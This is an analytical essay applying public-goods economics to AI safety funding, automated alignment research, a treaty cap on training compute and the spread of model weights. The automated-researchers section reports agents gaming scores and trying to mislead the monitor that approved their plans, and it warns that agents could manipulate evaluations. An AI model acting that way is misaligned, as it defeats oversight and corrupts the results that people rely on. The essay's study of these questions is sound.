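The shortfall in the three-developer example was much smaller under the summation rule, where the developers supplied 2.30 units of effort and 2.83 would have been best. But the example counted only the developers' own losses. If safety is worth another 1,000 to everybody else, the best total rises to ln 1,017, or 6.92, while the top developer still stops at 2.30. The probability of avoiding a disaster is then 0.90, compared with 0.999 at the best total. The best argument for paying for research with public money is that most of the benefit goes to people who take no part in the decision.

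### Who pays, and crowding out

Under the summation rule, no particular party has to contribute, but in the three-developer example the top developer pays the whole cost. A public grant may then add nothing.

If a government pays for 1 unit of safety research, the top developer cuts its own effort from 2.30 to 1.30, just as it did when the low developer supplied a unit out of conscience. The total stays at 2.30, and the grant only raises the top developer's payoff from 6.70 to 7.70. Economists call this crowding out. A grant adds to the total only if it exceeds 2.30, because the developer has then cut its own effort to zero.

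A subsidy for each unit of work does better. If the government pays 41 per cent of the cost, a unit costs the top developer 0.59 instead of 1, and the developer chooses to supply 2.83 units.

| Public support | Cost to the government | Top developer's own effort | Total | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Grant of 1 unit | 1 | 1.30 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| Grant of 2.30 units | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
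| Grant of 2.83 units | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 | 0.94 |
| 41 per cent subsidy | 1.17 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.94 |

The weakness of a subsidy is that somebody has to decide what counts as safety research. A company that gets 41 per cent of its costs back has a reason to call ordinary product work safety research.

Real funds differ a lot from the model, in which a single party pays for everything. Sixteen bodies back the Alignment Project, probably in part because funders get something for themselves. In Justine Brooks (2026), *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, the Canadian research organisation CIFAR announced that its contribution would support four Canadian projects, at up to $165,000 a year each. Canada would benefit from safer AI even if others funded the research, but it has to fund projects at home to get the research jobs as well.

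Crowding out also assumes that a company regards outside research as a perfect replacement for its own. But Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said in the government's press release that the company's gift complemented its internal work and that the hardest problems need "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". A company would say this in any case, but the view is reasonable, because a team that shares a developer's assumptions is likely to miss the same things.

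If ρ is 0.5 in the constant-elasticity formula from the first section, research from two sources is worth more than the plain sum. With a public grant of 1 unit, the top developer cuts its own effort even more sharply, from 2.30 to 0.59, but the combined amount rises to 3.14 and P rises to 0.96. So a fall in a company's own safety budget after a public grant does not prove that the grant was wasted. Finding out whether the existing funds have crowded anything out would require the developers' budgets, and the funds are probably too small to have a visible effect on them.

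### Attempts that add up and attempts that repeat

The chance of a research breakthrough can depend on the total number of attempts across all teams. Blomquist and colleagues class breakthroughs as best-shot goods because a discovery has to be made only once, but that does not quite follow. If a safety problem can be solved by one good idea, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, a hundred attempts give a 63 per cent chance of success. Three teams that each make a hundred different attempts have a 95 per cent chance between them, the same as one team making three hundred. Varian's function, 1 − e^(−x), describes this kind of search almost perfectly if a unit of effort is a hundred attempts.

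If all three teams instead work through the same hundred ideas in secret, their joint chance is still 63 per cent. Together they test only as many ideas as the busiest team does, which is the best-shot rule. Real research lies somewhere between summation and best-shot. Publishing results moves it towards summation, and publishing failures helps as much as publishing successes, because other teams then know what not to try.

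Blomquist and colleagues draw from the best-shot rule the advice to concentrate resources on a few hard problems. This makes most sense for work that has a minimum size, such as building a particle accelerator, which is useless if only half built. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues proposed an AI Safety Project, which they compared to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. The AI Safety Project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and advanced models.

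They foresaw two problems. The project might not get adequate access to the models it wanted to study, and it might draw safety researchers away from frontier laboratories, which may not be worthwhile. A researcher who moves from a company to a public project doesn't increase the total amount of safety research, and she reduces it if she had better access to models in her old job.

Access is still a problem for outside researchers. The Alignment Project can provide cloud computing and credits for commercial models, but these credits generally let researchers query a model without seeing its parameters or how the developer trained it. Only developers and the people they let in can work on unreleased models, so an extra million pounds for a university adds little to that part of the total.

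A shortage of researchers may also limit what money can buy. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment work, with far more promising directions than people to pursue them. If so, some of a new fund's money may go to hiring people away from other safety work. But the Alignment Project turned down more than nine in ten applicants. Although some of those proposals were no doubt weak, more money would probably have paid for more research.

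### Safety results that also raise capability

Sharing is harder when a safety result also makes AI more powerful, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, might help an overseer notice a problem and also help a developer build a riskier system. Blomquist and colleagues think some work separates fairly cleanly from capability, including monitoring tools for harmful content, testing protocols, incident procedures and shutdown mechanisms. Alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for overseeing very capable systems are much harder to separate.

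Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began as a topic in AI safety. By a rough count in *A genealogy of AI safety*, the number of papers on it rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025 as it became standard practice in training models.

One benefit of an overlap like this is that a company has a reason to do safety work that also improves its products, even when it cares little about safety. If each unit of research brings the developer that does it 0.5 in better products, the top developer bears a net cost of only 0.5 per unit and supplies 3.00 units instead of 2.30.

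But the company earns that extra 0.5 only while its rivals don't have the result. If it publishes, it loses the advantage and goes back to 2.30. If it keeps the result secret, it does more research but protects only its own systems, so the research is no longer a public good. Blomquist and colleagues have a similar worry about calling AI safety a public good. Companies may invest less if everyone expects them to give away advances they paid for. Governments may be just as reluctant to share a result that could help a rival state.

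Some of this research may even reduce the total. A published safety technique does so if it makes every model more capable and the added capability creates more risk than the technique removes. Blomquist and colleagues also warn of "safety-washing", in which developers describe capability advances in the language of safety. They suggest that trusted intermediaries could pass on safety results, or that developers could disclose the main principles and withhold the sensitive details.

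### Automated alignment researchers

The figures so far are based on the assumption that a unit of research costs about the same whoever does it, which may soon stop being true. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports on AI agents that do alignment research with little human help. Anthropic's fellows programme supported the work.

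Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures, meaning ways a model departs from what its developers intend, that already had public benchmarks. The ten include deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, they ran five agents in parallel, all using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

Each agent worked in a loop for up to 48 hours. It read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one graphics chip. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result to a forum that the other four could read. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed, averaged so that a method that failed on any one benchmark got zero. The agents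 could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For each failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

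For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, while the six human proposals closed an average of 20 per cent.

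The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans submitted an idea with no chance to improve it, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods per failure and kept the one with the best score. Scores are noisy, so the best of 150 will partly reflect luck. Anthropic also puts the agents' best deception method only 20 per cent ahead of the strongest human idea, which the averages don't show. A fairer test would have given the human researchers 48 hours to run experiments too.

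The cost difference is harder to explain away. An agent costs about $4 an hour in model usage, while Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours, though this excludes the graphics chips and the work of building the benchmarks. Human guidance didn't seem to help the agents, since thirty runs that began from a human proposal did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction.

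Chen and colleagues also had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best method had closed 65 per cent of the gap to a perfect score in an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten failures, so it does not show that the two versions were about equally safe overall.

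Chen and colleagues confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4 per cent). In 26 of these the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, and in others it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. None of the methods they reported as successes was among the 39. They note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might manipulate the evaluation itself.

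The larger doubt is about research that no benchmark can score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment research includes important fuzzy tasks, many of which are hard to supervise. Automated research on such tasks could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to this kind of research, so their study supports cheap automation only for problems that people already know how to measure.

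### Cheap research and the best-shot rule

If research costs $4 an hour, the party with the most computing power can do more of it than everyone else put together. This would not by itself show that safety research is moving towards the best-shot rule, because the top developer does all the work under the summation rule as well. The rules differ in whether a smaller party's work still adds to the total.

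Cheaper research can change which developer does the work. Suppose the middle developer has the most computing power, and automation cuts its cost to 0.1 a unit while the others still pay 1. Its benefit-cost ratio rises from 5 to 50, above the top developer's 10. It now supplies 3.91 units, P rises to 0.98 and the top developer stops contributing. Everyone is safer, but they now depend on a company that values safety half as much as the top developer does. If the cost fell to 0.1 for all three, the top developer would still do the work, supplying 4.61 units.

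There is some evidence that small contributions still count. When Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment without the shared forum, so that the five agents could not read one another's results, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 per cent. In a separate comparison, removing the literature survey cut it from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent. These figures are only suggestive, because each comes from a single run, but they fit the idea that the agents were adding to a stock of published work, most of which humans had produced. A university could also run these experiments, since they used small open-weight models and one chip per method, and Anthropic has released the software that runs the agents.

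Other results in the same study point towards best-shot. Agents working on the same failure converged on the same approach. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods used a published technique that trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and on power seeking 95 per cent used one family of methods. If ten companies ran similar agents that had read the same papers, they would probably repeat much of one another's work. The agents would also share any blind spot in the underlying model, so adding more of them would not correct it.

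When Chen and colleagues pushed the agents towards unusual ideas by accepting only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the winning method for power seeking did much better in open-ended audits, but the one for sycophancy did worse. Variety may be more useful on problems where no good benchmark shows which approach is right.

The case for treating safety research as best-shot is strongest for work on the newest models. Chen and colleagues expect that harder failures may appear only when an agent works for days, and that observing them will take many long and expensive runs. Also, only Anthropic could provide the early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Perhaps two or three contributors in the world could do this work, and they face the best-shot problem of each waiting for another to act.

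A public fund that wants to avoid crowding out private research should stay away from problems with good benchmarks, because a large developer can put cheap agents to work on those at any time. The fund would probably add more by paying for ways to measure failures that nobody can yet score, and for people who check automated research without relying on the model that produced it.

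## A treaty cap on training compute

A compute cap, which limits the computation anyone may use to train a model, looks like a weakest-link good, because a single developer who exceeds it may still build the system that the others gave up. Safety research is less fragile, since a laboratory that does none leaves everyone else's research intact.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning the development of any AI system that uses more than an agreed amount of computation, with an international agency to enforce the ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a much fuller draft of fifteen articles in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a non-profit whose researchers expect superintelligence built with present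 methods to end in catastrophe. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

### What the draft would limit

Scher and colleagues measure a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it uses.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, approved techniques only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
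| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations, the draft's main limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the draft, counts about 30 above 10²⁵, the earliest of them GPT-4. Developers have published many of these models, so nobody can withdraw them from use, and the draft only limits how much further anyone may train them. An international technical body could allow larger runs for narrow purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

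Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they limit training compute instead. They set the limit low because they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

Inspectors would count chips because they cannot see operations. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s need about a week for 10²² operations and two years for 10²⁴, so someone with a smaller cluster would struggle to break the cap. Governments would have 120 days to find and register the larger clusters. They would update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Owners would keep their chips, and the large data centres could stay where they are.

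Limits on chips alone would not be enough, because better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. The draft therefore also restricts research that would significantly raise general capability or sharply cut the computation needed to reach it. It also restricts research that would make cheating easier, such as ways of spreading a training run over many sites.

### Who has to take part

A state matters to the cap only if someone on its territory could exceed it. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so Scher and colleagues would begin with those two governments. But they want worldwide membership eventually, which makes sense because a country without chips today could buy some later or take in a company trying to escape the rules.

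The United States and China would form an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Both would have to consent to a short-notice inspection of a suspected site or a formal finding that somebody had broken the agreement. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory. Each would also run its own intelligence effort and receive everything the technical body learned, so either might well know about a breach that the Council could not officially declare.

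States that stayed out could not normally buy AI chips or chip-making machines from members. They could still rent computing power in member countries, where inspectors could watch what they ran, although Scher and colleagues note that members could cut off that access too. If an outsider tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. As a last resort they could take Protective Actions, the draft's term for measures that include cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres. Members would agree in advance not to retaliate against another member that took Protective Actions within the rules.

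A member that wanted to withdraw from the treaty would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and chip-making machines. Other members could still take Protective Actions against it after it left.

Much of this comes from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining, and North Korea left the treaty and acquired them too. Scher and colleagues credit the treaty with keeping the number of nuclear states down, but they think a single exception would be too many for superintelligence.

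### How the group of possible defectors grows

The set of actors that could break the cap can change. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year as algorithms have improved. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. If the requirement instead fell sixfold a year, a rate assumed here for illustration, the model would need about 4.6 × 10²³, less than half the draft's limit.

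The table gives the number of H100 chips needed to perform these operations in a 90-day run. Each chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the speed underlying Scher and colleagues' estimates for 16 chips.

| Years from now | Operations needed, threefold fall | Chips | Operations needed, sixfold fall | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 | 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 4,300 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
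| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1,400 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 360 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 480 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 60 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 160 | 7.7 × 10²² | 10 |

At the 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip, 13,000 chips cost roughly $400 million, which few companies or governments could spend on one cluster. After three years the chips would cost about $15 million at the threefold rate and $2 million at the sixfold rate. Many start-ups could raise either sum. Skilled staff and electricity would add to the cost, but the number of possible defectors would still have grown from a handful to perhaps hundreds.

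The cluster also becomes easier to hide. Scher and colleagues think authorities could easily find a site with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. In three years, the cluster needed to train the same model shrinks from a size that is easy to find to one in the uncertain range, or, at the faster rate, to one that is difficult to find.

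A fixed cap also loosens with time. After three years of threefold annual improvement, a developer that obeyed the limit of 10²⁴ operations could train a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today. At the sixfold rate, the figure would be 2.2 × 10²⁶. To hold capability steady, the two governments would have to cut the cap by the same factor every year and shrink permitted private clusters along with it. The rules would eventually cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.

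Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. The technical body would have time to lower the limits during a steady decline, but might have almost none after one large discovery.

This is the reason for the restrictions on research. If the restrictions worked, the numbers in the table would stay close to the top row. Fairly few people would have to obey them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and the head of an Amazon research laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget. But compliance by researchers is much closer to a pure weakest-link problem than compliance by chip owners, because one published shortcut lowers the computation that everybody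 needs, including those who would never have found it themselves. Publication makes safety research add up across laboratories, and it does the same for research that makes the cap easier to break.

### A few suppliers in place of many users

It would be easier to monitor the companies that make AI chips than the thousands of organisations that own the chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips also need.

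Restricting the chip supply involves an unusual combination of the best-shot and weakest-link rules. A chip needs every stage of production, so restraint at any one stage is enough to stop the supply. If ASML sold no machines, new factories for these chips could not open, even if every other supplier were willing. Across stages, the strictest one therefore determines the supply, as under the best-shot rule. Within a stage, the weakest-link rule applies, and every supplier has to hold back because a buyer turned away by one memory maker can go to another. Control is therefore easiest at the stage with the fewest suppliers. Lithography for these chips has only one, so control there requires the cooperation of one company and, in practice, one government.

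Taiwan must also cooperate, although China claims it as part of its own territory. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it admits international inspectors under an arrangement with the United States. They suggest doing the same for chips.

Controlling chip manufacture has two weaknesses. It does nothing about chips that customers already own, which is why the draft also requires a search for existing clusters. China is also building its own supply chain, which already produces some notable AI chips. If that chain matures, each stage will have more suppliers, and controlling one company will no longer be enough to control the supply. The United States restricts sales of high-end chips to China, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it has allowed some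 under licence, including Nvidia's H200.

The draft treaty controls chip-making equipment more strictly than chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but transferring the equipment would need the agreement of both the United States and China. Chips are useful for a few years, but a factory keeps making new ones, and Scher and colleagues worry that a state could join, build up a chip industry and then leave. The Council could also limit the number of chips made each year.

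Scher and colleagues could have proposed that members destroy their chips and close the factories. A state that decided to break the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, and others would have time to stop it. Their proposal leaves the chips in place because existing AI models are useful, but this gives other states less warning if a member breaks the agreement.

### What a lone breaker stands to gain

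Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, nobody gains by doing less than the rest, but a state that breaks a compute cap may win the AI race while the others comply with it.

In this example, two states each choose whether to comply with the cap or breach it. The numbers are illustrative, and each entry is the payoff to the state making the choice.

| Own choice | Other state complies | Other state breaches |
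|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 | 0 |
| Breach | 3 or 6 | 2 |

If a lone breaker gets 3, this is an assurance game, and a state should comply if it thinks there is at least a two-in-three chance that the other will. As in the minimum-effort games, the confidence required rises with the number of parties. If the others decide independently and one breach leaves every complier with 0, a state facing five others needs to be 92 per cent sure of each, and one facing nineteen needs to be 98 per cent sure. So the cap could fail as the number of possible defectors grows, even if none of them wants to race.

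If a lone breaker gets 6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and greater trust makes no difference.

Much of the disagreement about a cap is over whether that number is above or below 4. MIRI calls the race a coordination problem, on the grounds that nobody benefits from building a machine that goes rogue. Scher and colleagues call the incentive to cheat illusory. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper written with AI assistance, argues instead that racing ahead is in each party's interest whatever the others do.

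Putting a probability on losing control helps show why they differ. Suppose that winning the race is worth 8 if the system stays under control and 0 otherwise. A state that puts the chance of losing control at 25 per cent expects 6 from a lone breach, and one that puts it at 62.5 per cent expects 3. Above 50 per cent, a state does better by complying when others comply. MIRI's researchers put the chance well above 50 per cent, so for them this is an assurance game.

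They also argue that a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to make governments stop, but with these payoffs a lone breaker would still expect 7.2. Complying is the better choice only if a government values loss of control at −32 or lower, which is four times as far below zero as victory is above it. A government that took extinction seriously might easily do so, but one that thought mainly about coming second to a rival would not.

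Dasdan also explains why repeated dealings may not help. States can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if they are patient, can observe one another and expect the game to continue. A state that expects superintelligence to give it a permanent advantage may think the game is about to end. His main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite international talks on weapons. The parallel is weak, since neither army feared that its own drones would destroy it.

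In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett put problems like this in a separate category, mutual restraint, in which states supply the good by agreeing not to do something, such as testing nuclear weapons. That category seems to fit a compute cap better than weakest-link does. Building a dike takes money and labour, and a poor islander may be unable to provide her share. A state can obey a cap at little direct expense, but it gives up the advantage it might have gained. Subsidies for weaker parties might raise a low dike, but they would not address this obstacle, which is the main one for a cap.

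### Changing the payoffs

Enforcement can turn the dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose a party that breaks the cap alone gets 6 if undetected, but loses its chips and gets 0 if caught. A 50% chance of detection lowers its expected payoff to 3, the same as in the assurance game. Any chance above a third makes complying the better choice when others comply.

Enforcement depends on someone being able to carry out the punishment. As precedents for Protective Actions, Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberweapon that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A threat to bomb data centres in China or the United States would be much less credible, and much more dangerous if believed. So the draft's enforcement is strongest against the states that matter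 least to the cap at the start.

Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option in the notes to the draft but left it out of the text. The United States and China could each install switches in the other's large clusters to shut down the chips permanently. Either country could then punish a breach without a military attack, but each would have to accept that its rival could disable much of its AI industry in an unrelated dispute.

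Enforcing the cap would itself be a public good, with its own aggregation rule. *Transnational Public Goods* classes treaty enforcement, such as efforts against smuggling, as a weaker-link good and treaty verification as a better-shot good. Smugglers would probably move chips out through the member with the laxest customs service, but one good intelligence agency could find a hidden data centre for everyone.

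### The time that partial compliance buys

Supporters of a cap can reply that it would do some good even if not everyone complied. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect that if the United States and China both paused, the next closest developer would need a couple of years to catch up. They are unsure how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

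| Who stops | Who reaches the old frontier next | Time bought |
|---|---|---|
| China only | The United States is already there | None |
| United States only | A Chinese company | About six months |
| United States and China | The next closest developer | A couple of years |
| Everyone able to exceed the cap | Nobody | As long as the agreement holds |

Under the pure weakest-link rule, the top three rows would be worth nothing. Two of them are worth something, so the cap is a weaker-link good. The usual definition in *Transnational Public Goods* treats the parties alike, but here their order matters. American restraint gains time by itself, while Chinese restraint does so only once the United States has stopped. The two estimates date from 2025 and compare published models, so a secret project could change the order.

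A smaller party's compliance also becomes more valuable as others join. A developer two years behind the frontier doesn't affect when a disaster would happen while the leaders are racing, but its progress determines the date once they have stopped. This suggests that the number of essential contributors grows as the agreement succeeds, as well as when the computation needed falls.

The more time a cap between the two leading powers gained, the less reason a third country would have to accept the burden of joining. Arce and Sandler's paper includes a game with a similar incentive. Each unit of effort reduces the contributor's payoff by 2, and each player receives 3 if one of them contributes a unit and 4 if both do. If both contribute, each is left with 2. If only one does, the contributor is left with 1 and the other with 3. Each therefore wants the other to contribute, even though the good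 is a weaker-link one.

A halt also helps only if people use the time. Scher and colleagues think it may have to last decades. They say that five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they doubt that AI systems could do the safety research quickly, because early ones may be unable to solve the problem or may be misaligned themselves. Later results from Chen and colleagues weaken this doubt for problems that researchers can already measure, so a pause of a few years may be more useful than it seemed in 2025 and still be too short.

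### Opponents and rival proposals

Many people who want to slow AI down still reject a compute cap. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI. According to *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report on the essay in Diario TI, he considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first. Instead of capping compute, he would have a qualified agency block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He gives no values for the thresholds.

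Amodei nevertheless accepts part of the weakest-link argument. He wants the rules to be mandatory because a single company that ignored them could endanger the public. His law would apply only to frontier companies, which fits the idea that only those able to do the dangerous thing have to contribute.

OpenAI's leaders published a similar proposal on the same day, 30 November 2026. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that they suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One yardstick would be perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone as a reason for common standards, which is how a player in an assurance game would reason.

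Unlike a cap on compute, a limit on capability doesn't loosen as algorithms improve. A model that crosses the threshold is covered whether its training took 10²⁶ operations or 10²³. But testers learn what a model can do only during or after training. By then the dangerous system may already exist, and Scher and colleagues argue that controls would have to cover its use as well as its training. A capability limit is also hard for one country to check in another. A national regulator can order a company to hand over a model for testing, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other examine its best systems freely. Two governments that distrust each other can at least count chips. Capability thresholds therefore look more suitable for national law, and compute limits for a treaty.

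Other plans limit how developers divide their computing power rather than the size of a training run. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) mentions proposals that would hold the share used for research below 20 per cent. Such plans would slow progress without stopping it, and would probably be harder for a rival to check than the number of chips.

Another objection is that a cap could help governments oppress people. The draft would concentrate AI hardware in monitored sites and have officials track researchers. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse these powers. They reply that the race carries a greater danger of the same kind, because if a company built a superintelligence that it could control, perhaps one to ten people would hold that power. They also concede that the agreement would give up useful AI systems and the American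 lead, and impose costs on industry. Finally, they see early signs that developers can raise capability by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which a cap on training does not address.

Governments are far from adopting anything like the draft. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reports. Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, wants Congress to ban superintelligence. The public may be more receptive to a slowdown than the White House. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, though the question did not mention a treaty.

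MIRI does not expect governments to adopt the draft in one step. It proposes that the United States and China first jointly promise to avoid uses such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then share information about powerful systems and give notice of large training runs, and later negotiate limits. In September 2026 the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November the US Treasury secretary said that Trump and President Xi Jinping had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. These are steps towards the confidence-building that MIRI wants to start with, but none of them limits training.

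If a cap comes out of such talks, its level will matter as much as the list of signatories. Arce and Sandler note that most states in the 1985 Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions had already made the required 30 per cent cut, or were well on the way to it, when they adopted the protocol. They also cite work by Barrett showing that states are most likely to agree on treaties that achieve little. States would readily sign a cap set above the largest planned training run, and everyone could comply without slowing down. The limit of 10²⁴ operations would force both governments to stop work that their companies are already doing.

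## Keeping dangerous model weights from spreading

Governments would use a compute cap to stop anyone from building a dangerous model. If a developer builds one anyway, the next task is to stop copies from spreading. A finished model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), so anyone who obtains the weights avoids nearly all the cost.

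Weights spread when someone steals or leaks them, or when the developer publishes them, making the model "open-weight". Neither can be undone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove a published model's safeguards, share copies and run them on private machines that nobody monitors. RAND counted at least one leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

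### The earliest release sets the date

Suppose that n organisations hold equally capable models, and that holder i's model gets out on date tᵢ. The public then has the capability from date

T = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ).

If four holders would keep their models secret for ten years but a fifth publishes after six months, everybody has the capability after six months, and better security at the other four would not change that date. RAND likewise says that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

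Keeping dangerous weights from spreading is closer to Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule than the compute cap is, because a developer that publishes its weights gives a finished model to people who could never have trained one. A developer that breaks a cap still has to build its model, and may then keep it under control.

The weakest-link rule also applies inside each company. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and armed break-ins. Stronger protection against one kind of attack does not make up for weak protection against another, and a single forgotten copy on a poorly guarded machine can undo otherwise excellent security. The non-profit FAR.AI similarly argues in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that frontier AI as a whole is only as safe as its weakest model.

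### Why well-meaning holders release too often

Nobody knows in advance which holder will let a model out. If each of n holders has a separate chance p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each holder has a 10 per cent chance of releasing the weights, the chance of a release is 41 per cent with five holders and 65 per cent with ten. If the 10 per cent is an annual risk, the average wait for the first release is about nine and a half years with one holder, just under two years with five and less than one year with ten.

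The 10 per cent need not come from greed or carelessness. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who can each take an action that affects all the others, and who all care only about the common good. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the action more often than is best for the group. This is the unilateralist's curse. It arises because the decision is made by whoever has the most favourable view of the action, and that person is probably too optimistic. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem at auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less.

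Their remedy is a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Unilateralist’s curse* suggests ways to apply it, such as a group decision procedure or a norm of deferring to the other members. Suppose releasing a model would be a mistake, and each of its five holders has a 10 per cent chance of favouring release. The chance of release is 41 per cent if any of them can act alone, but 0.9 per cent if release needs a majority.

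Giving every holder a veto would block too many beneficial releases. Suppose release would do more good than harm, and each of five holders independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it. At least one would veto it 41 per cent of the time, whereas a majority vote would block it 0.9 per cent of the time.

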